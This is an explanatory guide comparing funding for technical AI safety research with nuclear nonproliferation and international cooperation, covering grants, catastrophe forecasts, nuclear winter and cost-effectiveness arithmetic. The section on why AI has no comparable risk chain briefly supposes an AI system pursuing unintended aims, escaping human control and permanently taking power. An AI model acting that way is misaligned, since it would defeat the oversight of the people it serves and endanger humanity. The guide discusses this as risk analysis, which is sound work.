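# Choosing between AI safety research and international cooperation or nuclear nonproliferation as causes to fund

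## What are donors choosing between?

Cause prioritisation is research into which problems yield the most good for each additional dollar or hour of work. Some of it covers global catastrophes, where a donor has to decide which danger to work on and how. Three options come up often. Technical artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Nuclear nonproliferation is work to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons, and donors often fund it together with arms control and the prevention of nuclear war. International cooperation is joint action by states through treaties, institutions, dialogues and verification (checking that the parties keep to what they signed).

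Four organisations recur in the debate. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and funds projects for wealthy donors, mainly Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Founders Pledge describes itself in its *2025 Impact Report* as a nonprofit for entrepreneurs who want their giving to do the most good. It also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund open to any donor. Longview Philanthropy advises donors and helps to fund nuclear work. Rethink Priorities researches and compares causes, partly with quantitative models.

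### What a grant buys

A grant for technical AI safety research mostly pays a research team's salaries for a year, plus computing power if the work needs it. The team produces proofs, experiments, software or papers. This work reduces risk only if it yields a useful method and AI developers use it, so the value of the grant depends on the likelihood of both. Coefficient Giving has supported the field since 2015, including work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended) and control (keeping it from doing damage even if its aims are wrong). It also supports AI governance, which is separate from technical research.

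Nuclear grants aim instead to influence governments. Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a review from about 2015, observed that almost any progress on nuclear weapons needs a government to change something or refrain from changing it. So donors pay for policy analysis at think tanks and universities, training for future analysts, advocacy, and "track II" diplomacy, in which analysts meet current and former officials, often from rival states, outside official negotiations.

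A recent set of grants gives a fair idea of the range of nuclear work that donors can fund. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of funders including Longview and Founders Pledge chose twelve projects from nearly 500 applications. The Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, received $680,000 for work on deterrence and managing escalation in a crisis. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. A London research centre on verification received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve projects is mainly about preventing another state from acquiring nuclear weapons.

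That gap is an old one. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) reports that George Perkovich, who directed the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did not see what a philanthropist could fund to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. Other specialists later suggested some options to Coefficient Giving, including advocacy for an agreement to keep Iran from getting a weapon and support for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A donor could pay for open-source analysis that IAEA staff need, or for workshops where they learn to use satellite imagery and large data sets. These options are real but narrow, and a donor who gives to "nonproliferation" should expect much of the money to go to preventing nuclear war in general.

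The case for securing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, is simpler. Terrorists cannot afford to make the material, so they would have to steal or buy it, and better guards and accounting prevent that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that specialises in this problem, used a series of summits between 2010 and 2016 to build support for binding global security standards, which did not then exist. Perkovich, however, thought that governments were already dealing with the problem and that outside groups could add little.

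Unofficial dialogues cost less than most policy programmes, but their results are harder to see. Founders Pledge gave $250,000 to Pacific Forum to start a dialogue on nuclear weapons and strategy among American, Russian and Chinese experts. The hope is that participants will carry ideas back to their governments and know whom to call in a crisis. Perkovich gave GiveWell the example of India and Pakistan, which had agreed to give each other 24 hours' notice of missile tests. The agreement left out cruise missiles, and he and others were trying to persuade both countries to add them.

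International cooperation programmes work on relations between states rather than on a single weapon. Founders Pledge put $550,000 into Global Shield, a new organisation that lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes. It also paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 to bring together experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It reasoned that the three Asian economies make much of the equipment behind advanced AI but have no standing forum on its risks. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, which sets out the reasoning behind such grants, treats cooperation between great powers as a precondition for getting through the arrival of powerful new technologies safely. If so, funding cooperation reduces several dangers at once, though it reduces none of them if governments ignore the dialogues.

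### Where the options overlap

Nonproliferation is one kind of international cooperation. It relies on a treaty between states and an inspectorate that states set up together, so a grant for IAEA workshops belongs under both headings. Treaties on AI are international cooperation too. They also count as AI safety in the broad sense, since they are meant to prevent harm from AI, but they are not technical research.

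These causes overlap in the funders' own accounts. Inter Mediate, a group of former diplomats who run back channels between hostile governments, received $440,000 from the nuclear consortium for work with pairs of nuclear rivals. Founders Pledge contributed about $40,000 of that sum and reports it under "strengthening diplomatic channels". Adding the "nuclear" and "cooperation" money from the two accounts would therefore count that contribution twice. Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to bring advanced AI into a curriculum for arms control professionals, a grant that could be classed as cooperation, nuclear policy and AI governance all at once.

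Donors can avoid part of the problem by asking who must act for their money to lower the risk. Technical research works through the people who build AI systems, and it can succeed even if governments never agree on anything. Treaty work needs at least two governments to act, while efforts to guard fissile material can succeed in one country at a time.

### The terms of the comparison

Expected impact is the sum of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a $1 million project had one chance in 10,000 of preventing a war that would kill 100 million people, its expected impact would be 10,000 lives saved, although the project would almost certainly achieve nothing. Donors can therefore have as much reason to fund work on improbable disasters as on everyday ones, but a small error in a guessed probability can greatly change the expected impact.

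The marginal dollar is the next dollar given to a cause, on top of what it already receives. If a dialogue already has the money for two meetings a year, the marginal dollar goes towards a third, which may do less good than either of the first two. So even a very important cause can be a poor place to give more money.

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For example, American and Russian nuclear arsenals had been shrinking since the end of the Cold War. Coefficient Giving thought this progress might continue without more philanthropy, so it was unsure how much a new donor could add.

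A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity survives it. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be such a catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. An AI system that permanently took power from people would be an existential catastrophe even if it left them alive. Funders define "global catastrophic" differently. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, reserved the term for risks that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, whereas Founders Pledge uses it for risks that could kill hundreds of millions or billions. The definition affects how the causes rank, because a nuclear war meets a threshold based on deaths more easily than one based on permanent damage.

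Funders also sort causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving treats the three as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness and illustrates them with lead poisoning:

- Importance is how large a problem is: lead poisoning accounts for around a million deaths a year.
- Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve: after Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels about 30% lower.
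- Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives now: before a dedicated fund began in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead.

A blood test shows whether a programme to reduce lead exposure works, but no such test exists for the probability of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. For goals like these, Coefficient Giving finds formal calculations for individual grants less useful and relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. It defines neglectedness by philanthropic money, but governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear risks, so the nuclear option looks much less neglected when government spending is included.

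### Tomasik's verdict of 2013

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) includes an early comparison of the three options, two short paragraphs long. Brian Tomasik wrote it at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. He focused on the danger that hostile states would race to build AI, and only briefly asked whether efforts to avert such a race were a good use of money.

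He suspected that "more direct MIRI-type research" had the higher expected value. For donors who did not want to fund MIRI, he thought international cooperation could be a valuable alternative because it was more mainstream. He doubted that it offered many easy gains, because plenty of people already pursue world peace. Nuclear nonproliferation, however, seemed to him relatively underfunded, even compared with charities that fight poverty. He also wondered whether GiveWell would study global cooperation in its own right, beyond its indirect effect on catastrophic risks.

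The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly publicised the problem of AI safety. In 2013 it took its present name and announced that it now did "one thing: research", with a shift towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose goals are good for people. Research on strategy was to take only a minority of its research budget. Part of the reason, according to MIRI (2013), was that strategic research was hard to buy because very few people knew enough to do it well, while MIRI had an advantage in working on the technical problem. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) acknowledged political challenges as well and explained that MIRI had chosen to specialise.

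The research that Tomasik preferred was theoretical work by a handful of people on systems that did not yet exist. Much technical AI safety research now consists of experiments on working models, so his preference does not automatically apply to it, even for a reader who shares his other assumptions.

Tomasik's verdict is also tentative. He used the word "suspect" and gave no probabilities or cost figures. He compared the type of work done at a single institute with a much broader list that runs from better verification and a stronger United Nations to trade, democracy and a weaker sense of nationalism. A donor could find one excellent project on that list even if the average one does little. However, Tomasik also cited Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue at the time. If Greenwood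 was right, those agreements had little counterfactual impact, at least on American weapons technology.

GiveWell, to which Tomasik addressed his question, is a charity evaluator best known for recommending programmes that save and improve lives in poor countries. By March 2013 it was already searching for new causes under the name GiveWell Labs. That month, in *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) discussed how to divide staff time between this search and GiveWell's traditional charity reviews. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

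In a 2014 post, GiveWell's Berger listed AI among three leading contenders for new funding. He set nuclear weapons aside because other philanthropists already gave them more attention, although he thought they could do comparable harm. Tomasik called nonproliferation underfunded, but he was comparing nuclear work with anti-poverty charities, whereas Berger compared it with other catastrophic risks, most of which attracted almost no philanthropy. Berger was also unsure about AI, noting that most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. His colleague Karnofsky, in a comment on the post, rated the cause considerably higher than Berger did.

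By March 2015 the doubts had eased. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called AI risk highly important, after a conference at which many experts had agreed that useful preparatory research was possible. It did not list nuclear weapons among its priorities. GiveWell was also looking for grants that would reduce several risks at once, such as work on food security, forecasting, general resilience and the governance of new technologies. These examples did not include the study of cooperation between states as a cause of its own, which Tomasik had asked for.

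MIRI's priorities have since changed. In a 2024 strategy update, it said that its first objective since 2023 had been to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Research was still an objective, but MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding in time without such policies, and it expected to give priority to policy and communications. A donor who gave to MIRI after that update because Tomasik preferred it would have largely funded work towards an international agreement.

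## How likely are an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one?

Tomasik gave no probabilities in 2013, but forecasters have published many since. Most of them think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity, but the order can reverse for a disaster that most people would survive. In one large tournament, forecasters with proven records thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. A percentage is therefore of little use to a donor who doesn't know which event it refers to.

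### The main estimates

Some nuclear forecasts estimate the chance of any nuclear war at all. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) pooled published estimates and got 0.986% a year. An earlier average by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez was 1.1% a year, with 0.38% for a war between the United States and Russia. At 1% a year, nuclear use before 2100 is more likely than not, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*. Ruhl calls all such figures deeply flawed, including his own, and cites Martin Hellman's range of 0.1% to 10% a year.

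Other forecasts set a minimum number of deaths. The Project for Study of the 21st Century, or PS21 (2015), polled 50 security experts on the chance of a war that would kill more people than the Second World War. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of reasoning.

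The Forecasting Research Institute had already covered both AI and nuclear weapons in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses for the wider category of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and included a similar question.

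| Forecasters and year | Event | Period | Nuclear | AI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl, 2023 | Nuclear war of any size | One year | 0.986% | Not covered | Pooling of published estimates |
| PS21, 2015 | War deadlier than the Second World War (about 80 million deaths) | 20 years | 6.8% | Not covered | Poll of 50 experts |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | Before 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Not covered | Two surveys with written reasoning |
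| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Individual forecasts and team debate |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Individual forecasts and team debate |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | One author's judgement |
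| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 100 years | Not covered | 5% | Survey; median answer |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed about the size of every risk, but both groups put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. Ord puts it at 100 times. The gap comes more from how many people would survive each kind of disaster than from how often the disasters would happen. Dividing the experts' median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, against one in 15 nuclear ones. The superforecasters' figures are roughly one in six and one in 54. These are rough estimates, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' ratios.

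The numbers also conflict. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.825% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 1% chance of a nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths before 2045. The second figure should be higher, because any war that killed 800 million people would also meet the lower threshold. The first forecast covers five more years, but that is too few to explain the gap. The two groups had different members and answered different questionnaires. A donor should expect errors of at least that size in any single row.

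Williams and colleagues also asked which events would change participants' forecasts. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and Iran's acquisition of a nuclear weapon would raise it by half. The median expert gave fighting between Russia and NATO a 5% chance, and each of the other two events a 25% chance by 2030. Summits between hostile countries did not change the median forecast.

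The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and that six such policies together would halve it. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe or came from South Asia. Very few came from East Asia or the Middle East, where several of these crises would begin.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

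Blast, heat and fallout would kill people in and around the targets. To kill billions, a nuclear war would probably have to ruin harvests in countries that no missile had hit. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cool the planet. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, traces this process from the first detonation to the food supply. The committee that wrote it reviewed existing research but ran no models of its own.

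The process starts with the choice of targets, which matters because dense city centres contain much more to burn than suburbs or missile fields. The number of warheads matters too. Many older studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than the world's arsenals now hold. The committee proposed baselines of 2,000 warheads for a large war and 150 for a regional one, and thought a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

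The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast can start more fires or put flames out. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air can carry soot upwards. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. There it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. The committee found that scientists know little about how much fuel modern cities hold, how rubble burns or how much soot rain would wash out.

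Most of the argument over the climate effects of nuclear war has been about one test case, a war between India and Pakistan with about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. In simulations by Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues, such a war cooled the globe for years. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, then modelled the fireball, the fires and the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) found that most of the soot did not rise above the weather systems, and that the changes in temperature were small, brief and concentrated around the Arctic.

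The two groups disagree over whether soot from the fires would stay in the air. Their estimates of how much soot the fires would produce are similar. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) gives up to 5 million tons in the earlier work and about 4 million in the Los Alamos work. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two approaches, traces the disagreement to how each group models the soot at its source and the kind of fire each expects.

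A later model suggests that the Rutgers and Los Alamos groups could each be right about different cities. It showed cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs set fire to dense urban areas, and little or none if they burned suburbs, ZME Science reported. Averaging the two groups' estimates is therefore risky. In a discussion of *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a critic objected to such an average because full firestorms form in one group's model and not in the other's. He thought that about 100 firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter. The Nagasaki bomb did not cause a firestorm, so the number of bombs alone is not enough to predict the cooling.

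Scientists agree much more about what happens once soot is high in the atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers largely accept that it would cool the planet substantially. One group found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could cool the planet as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Newer research often assumes an amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, relies on simulations that start with 5 million tonnes for a regional war and 150 million for a global one. Such work can show the effects of that soot, but not whether a real war would put that much into the stratosphere.

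Ross explains the split partly by where the scientists work. Those at universities and civilian government agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt them, and he argues that the laboratories benefit from a more aggressive nuclear policy. That is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it doesn't show that their simulations of fires are wrong. The split also follows employment less closely than he suggests. The critic of averaging says that full firestorms also form in the model from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

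The number of people who would starve after a nuclear war depends as much on politics as on climate. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that with 47 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, the world would have about 2,380 kilocalories of food per person per day in the second year. With 150 million tonnes, it would have about 1,080, too little to keep everyone alive. Both figures assume that countries share food equally, people eat the crops now fed to animals, and households waste nothing. If a person needs about 1,910 kilocalories a day, the world as a whole would run short at around 84 million tonnes of soot. Without international food trade, shortages would begin at about 10 million tonnes.

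*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war could kill over 2 billion people if fought between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion if fought between the United States and Russia. Their model leaves out several ways people might adapt, such as growing hardier crops, using greenhouses and producing foods that need little sunlight. It also assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year. But a government that feared famine might ban food exports, which would worsen hunger in poor importing countries.

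### Multiplying the chain

A calculation written for donors in early 2024 followed these steps through to extinction. It started with a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public. Users at the time gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, which works out at 1.31% a year.

The author next estimated that, if at least one nuclear weapon detonated, there would be a 4.22% chance that the world could not produce enough food. The estimate came from a simulation that used forecasts of how many weapons would explode and how many would hit cities, and soot estimates adapted from both climate groups. Those soot estimates differed by a factor of nearly 70.

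Last came the chance that humanity would die out if food ran short. The author put it at one in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. The product is:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00000000055

This is about a one in 1.8 billion chance each year. The author then combined it with a still lower figure from the history of past wars to reach a final estimate of about six in a trillion. The tournament's superforecasters put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war up to 2050 about 600,000 times higher than that.

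The figure for past wars accounts for a factor of about 90 in that gap. The product alone is still about 6,500 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. The first two numbers in the chain multiply to 0.055% a year, or about 4% by 2100 if the rate holds. That matches the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, although a food shortage and a death toll are different events. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the last number, the chance that the survivors of such a disaster would then die out.

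One in a million is a weak basis for so strong a conclusion. One reader objected that a typical species' lifespan includes good times and bad, whereas the calculation needs the danger to people who are already starving. The author replied that humans would be like an ordinary mammal only when food ran short, but that reply relies on an analogy rather than a measurement. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the Rutgers models, once guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would bring a one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 chance of extinction. His guess is for a worse winter than the calculation's threshold, but it is at least ten times higher than one in a million.

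Another objection is that the model could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. Her average estimate must then be at least 0.0001%, however convincing the low figure looks. The author answered that the true risk could as easily be lower than estimated as higher. That is true of a best guess, but expected impact depends on the average, which the possibility of a higher risk raises much more than the possibility of a lower risk reduces it.

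There are still physical reasons to think a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction. In Xia and colleagues' model, Australia produces more crops and fish than usual even in the worst nuclear winter. Many tournament participants also thought people on islands and in the Southern Hemisphere would survive.

The objection that matters most to donors is that the calculation's choice of event left out most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. A war that destroyed the economies of Russia and the NATO countries could leave a dictatorship in charge of advanced AI, or lead a desperate government to release biological weapons. Humanity might survive the war and still lose most of its future. The critic who raised this objection nevertheless agreed that nuclear war posed little direct risk of extinction and that AI deserved more money from donors concerned with future generations.

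The low estimate therefore supports ranking AI above nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction, but not the author's claim that AI is 1.7 million times more dangerous in that respect, because nobody has measured either of the two figures behind that claim.

### Why AI has no comparable chain

Researchers can at least measure the early steps of a nuclear war. They know roughly how many warheads exist, how far the heat of an explosion reaches and what fire did to two Japanese cities. They also have a record of close calls. Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville examined 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war and then wrote a probability model, which they discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast. There is little evidence about how people would respond to the famine and collapse that could follow.

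There is little evidence for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. For AI to take power from humanity, developers would have to build a system capable of it, the system would have to pursue aims they did not intend, and people would have to fail to stop it. Researchers can test present systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, but those tests do not show how often a much more capable system would escape control, or how often an escape would become permanent. No such escape has happened, so there is no past rate to use.

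Forecasters therefore have to choose a comparison, and the choice largely determines the answer. The 2024 calculation again started from the million-year life of a mammal species, which implies a risk from AI of one in a million a year. The author then raised this tenfold, to 0.001% a year, on his own judgement. Ord's 10% over a century is about 0.1% a year, a hundred times higher. Someone who sees AI as a new species competing with humans will start from a different comparison than someone who sees it as another industrial technology, and the available data give neither a compelling reason to change it.

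The Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion could bring experts and superforecasters to agree about risks when data could not. Its organisers put the two groups in teams together and offered prizes for accuracy. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they should have been able to converge on good predictions, but in most risk categories they did not. After months of discussion, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was still eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons. On the chance that a tenth of humanity would die, the groups differed by a factor of nearly six for AI and two for nuclear weapons.

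Track records have not settled the argument either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates, although accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100. The institute plans to check more of the forecasts in 2030, including those on deaths from nuclear weapons.

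The AI forecasts are also old. The tournament closed at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI researchers answered their survey in 2023. Nuclear forecasts go out of date more slowly, but wars and crises can make them outdated too. The researchers' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% instead of 5%.

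Good forecasters can disagree widely even on a narrow nuclear question. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that in March 2022, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The smaller gap between group medians therefore hides much disagreement among individuals, and the nuclear figures shouldn't be considered reliable just because they concern a physical process.

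### How AI could cause a nuclear war

The table treats the two risks as separate, but AI could set off a nuclear war, for example through the systems that warn of an attack and pass on orders. If military staff used AI to interpret radar and satellite data, it might catch false alarms that people would miss. It might also report an attack that was not happening, and people would have only minutes to question it. The danger would depend largely on how often the system made mistakes and whether officers still felt free to doubt it.

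Competition to build AI could create a danger of nuclear war before any military used the technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Miles Brundage warns that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller points out that this belief could be enough to prompt a strike even if the rival could never have succeeded. The first target might be a laboratory or data centre rather than a missile base, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country could still escalate.

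James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would make a successful first strike possible. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. The nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues gives him some support, because the median participant did not raise their forecast of catastrophe when assuming that missile submarines became easier to detect. But Mueller's argument is about what frightened leaders might think AGI could do, and a government could accept all of Fearon's technical points and still worry that its rival did not.

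The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous situation is a long period in which no government knows how far its rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and states to neglect safety and security. Kreps's solution depends on governments being open, which they may be least willing to do when they feel they are losing.

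A nuclear war that began in this way would count under "nuclear" in the table, though work on AI might have prevented it. A donor also cannot simply add the nuclear and AI percentages, because some futures in which AI goes badly also include a nuclear war. Hostility between great powers makes both dangers worse.

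## How is a risk estimate turned into impact per dollar?

To work out what a grant would achieve, a donor who accepts one of these forecasts also needs to know how far extra money would reduce the risk.

### The product formula

Donors often use importance, tractability and neglectedness as a loose checklist. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that a donor can multiply them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on their careers, calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Each factor is a fraction:

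- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. The share of the problem solved cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. The percentage increase in resources cancels between tractability and neglectedness in the same way. Neglectedness is lower in a crowded field because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that has $10 million, but only a 0.1% increase for one that has $1 billion.

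The terms cancel only if "the problem" and "resources" mean the same thing throughout. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to mistakes in such calculations, warns against using a broad definition for importance and a narrow one for spending. A donor would make this mistake by counting the whole risk of nuclear war but only the money that foundations spend on reducing it. If governments did nine-tenths of the relevant work, the result would be ten times too high. 80,000 Hours also tends to count only work aimed directly at a problem, but it makes up for this by lowering tractability, because doubling the direct work solves less of the problem when other people already do much of the work as a by-product.

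### Why the next dollar usually does less

Each extra dollar tends to do less good as a cause receives more money, because people take the best opportunities first. Many prioritisation models assume that these diminishing returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Raising funding from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a hundredth of the cost.

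If spending R dollars on a problem produces a benefit of k × ln(R), where k is a constant for that problem, then one more dollar produces a benefit of about k ÷ R. A cause that already receives ten times as much money as another must therefore be ten times as important or tractable for the next dollar to do as much good.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, explained why this pattern might be common. Imagine a field with ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, each group of ten costs ten times as much as the one before, for the same amount of progress. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt pointed to US drug approvals, which followed a roughly straight line while research budgets grew exponentially.

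He called the rule a first approximation and expected it to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a count of leading scientists that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but a square-root curve in young ones. Doubling a field's money lowers the value of the next dollar by about 29% on a square-root curve, compared with 50% on a logarithmic one. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used a still flatter curve for grants to GiveWell's charities, where doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%. If returns to AI safety or nuclear work follow a curve flatter than the logarithmic one, dividing by present spending exaggerates the advantage of the smaller field. *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that the 80,000 Hours framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

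Some problems also have thresholds. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* described logarithmic returns as an assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have created a real chance of vaccinating the world against COVID-19, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Treaties are a little like this, because a draft that governments never ratify doesn't bind them.

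The post argues that tractability varies less than people think. It starts with a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10%. If the problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve all of it, which is rare. If it were ten times less tractable, even 1,000 times the resources would solve only about 10%, and most solvable problems are easier than that. The tractability of most problems therefore falls within a factor of about 100. The argument assumes logarithmic returns and does not cover problems that nobody knows how to approach. A factor of 100 is still enough to reverse many comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons.

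### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. The two risks happen to match the AI researchers' median answer and Ord's guess for nuclear weapons, but the costs have no source.

Suppose that AI carries a 5% existential risk and that $100 million of technical research would cut it by a hundredth, to 4.95%. That is a cut of 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 50 per $1 billion. Suppose also that nuclear weapons carry a 0.1% existential risk and that $30 million would cut it by a hundredth, to 0.099%. That is a cut of 0.1 basis points, or about 3.3 per $1 billion. In this example, money spent on AI reduces existential risk 15 times as much per dollar, because the risk from AI is 50 times larger and the same proportional cut costs 3.3 times as much.

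The product formula gives the same answer if AI safety already receives $1 billion, nuclear work receives $300 million, and a doubling of either would cut its risk by a tenth:

AI: 500 basis points × 0.1 ÷ $1 billion = 50 basis points per $1 billion

Nuclear: 10 basis points × 0.1 ÷ $0.3 billion ≈ 3.3 basis points per $1 billion

This shortcut assumes that every dollar in a doubling of funding does equal good. If returns are logarithmic, the first dollars would do about 44% more good than the average dollar, but this is true for both causes, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

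If the donor instead counts only the lives of people alive today, the relevant nuclear event is a war that kills a billion people, which is much more likely than one that ends humanity's prospects. The costs and the proportional cuts in risk stay the same.

| | AI | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | 50 million |
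| Expected deaths prevented by a cut of one hundredth | 4 million | 500,000 |
| Cost of that cut | $100 million | $30 million |
| Cost per life saved | $25 | $60 |

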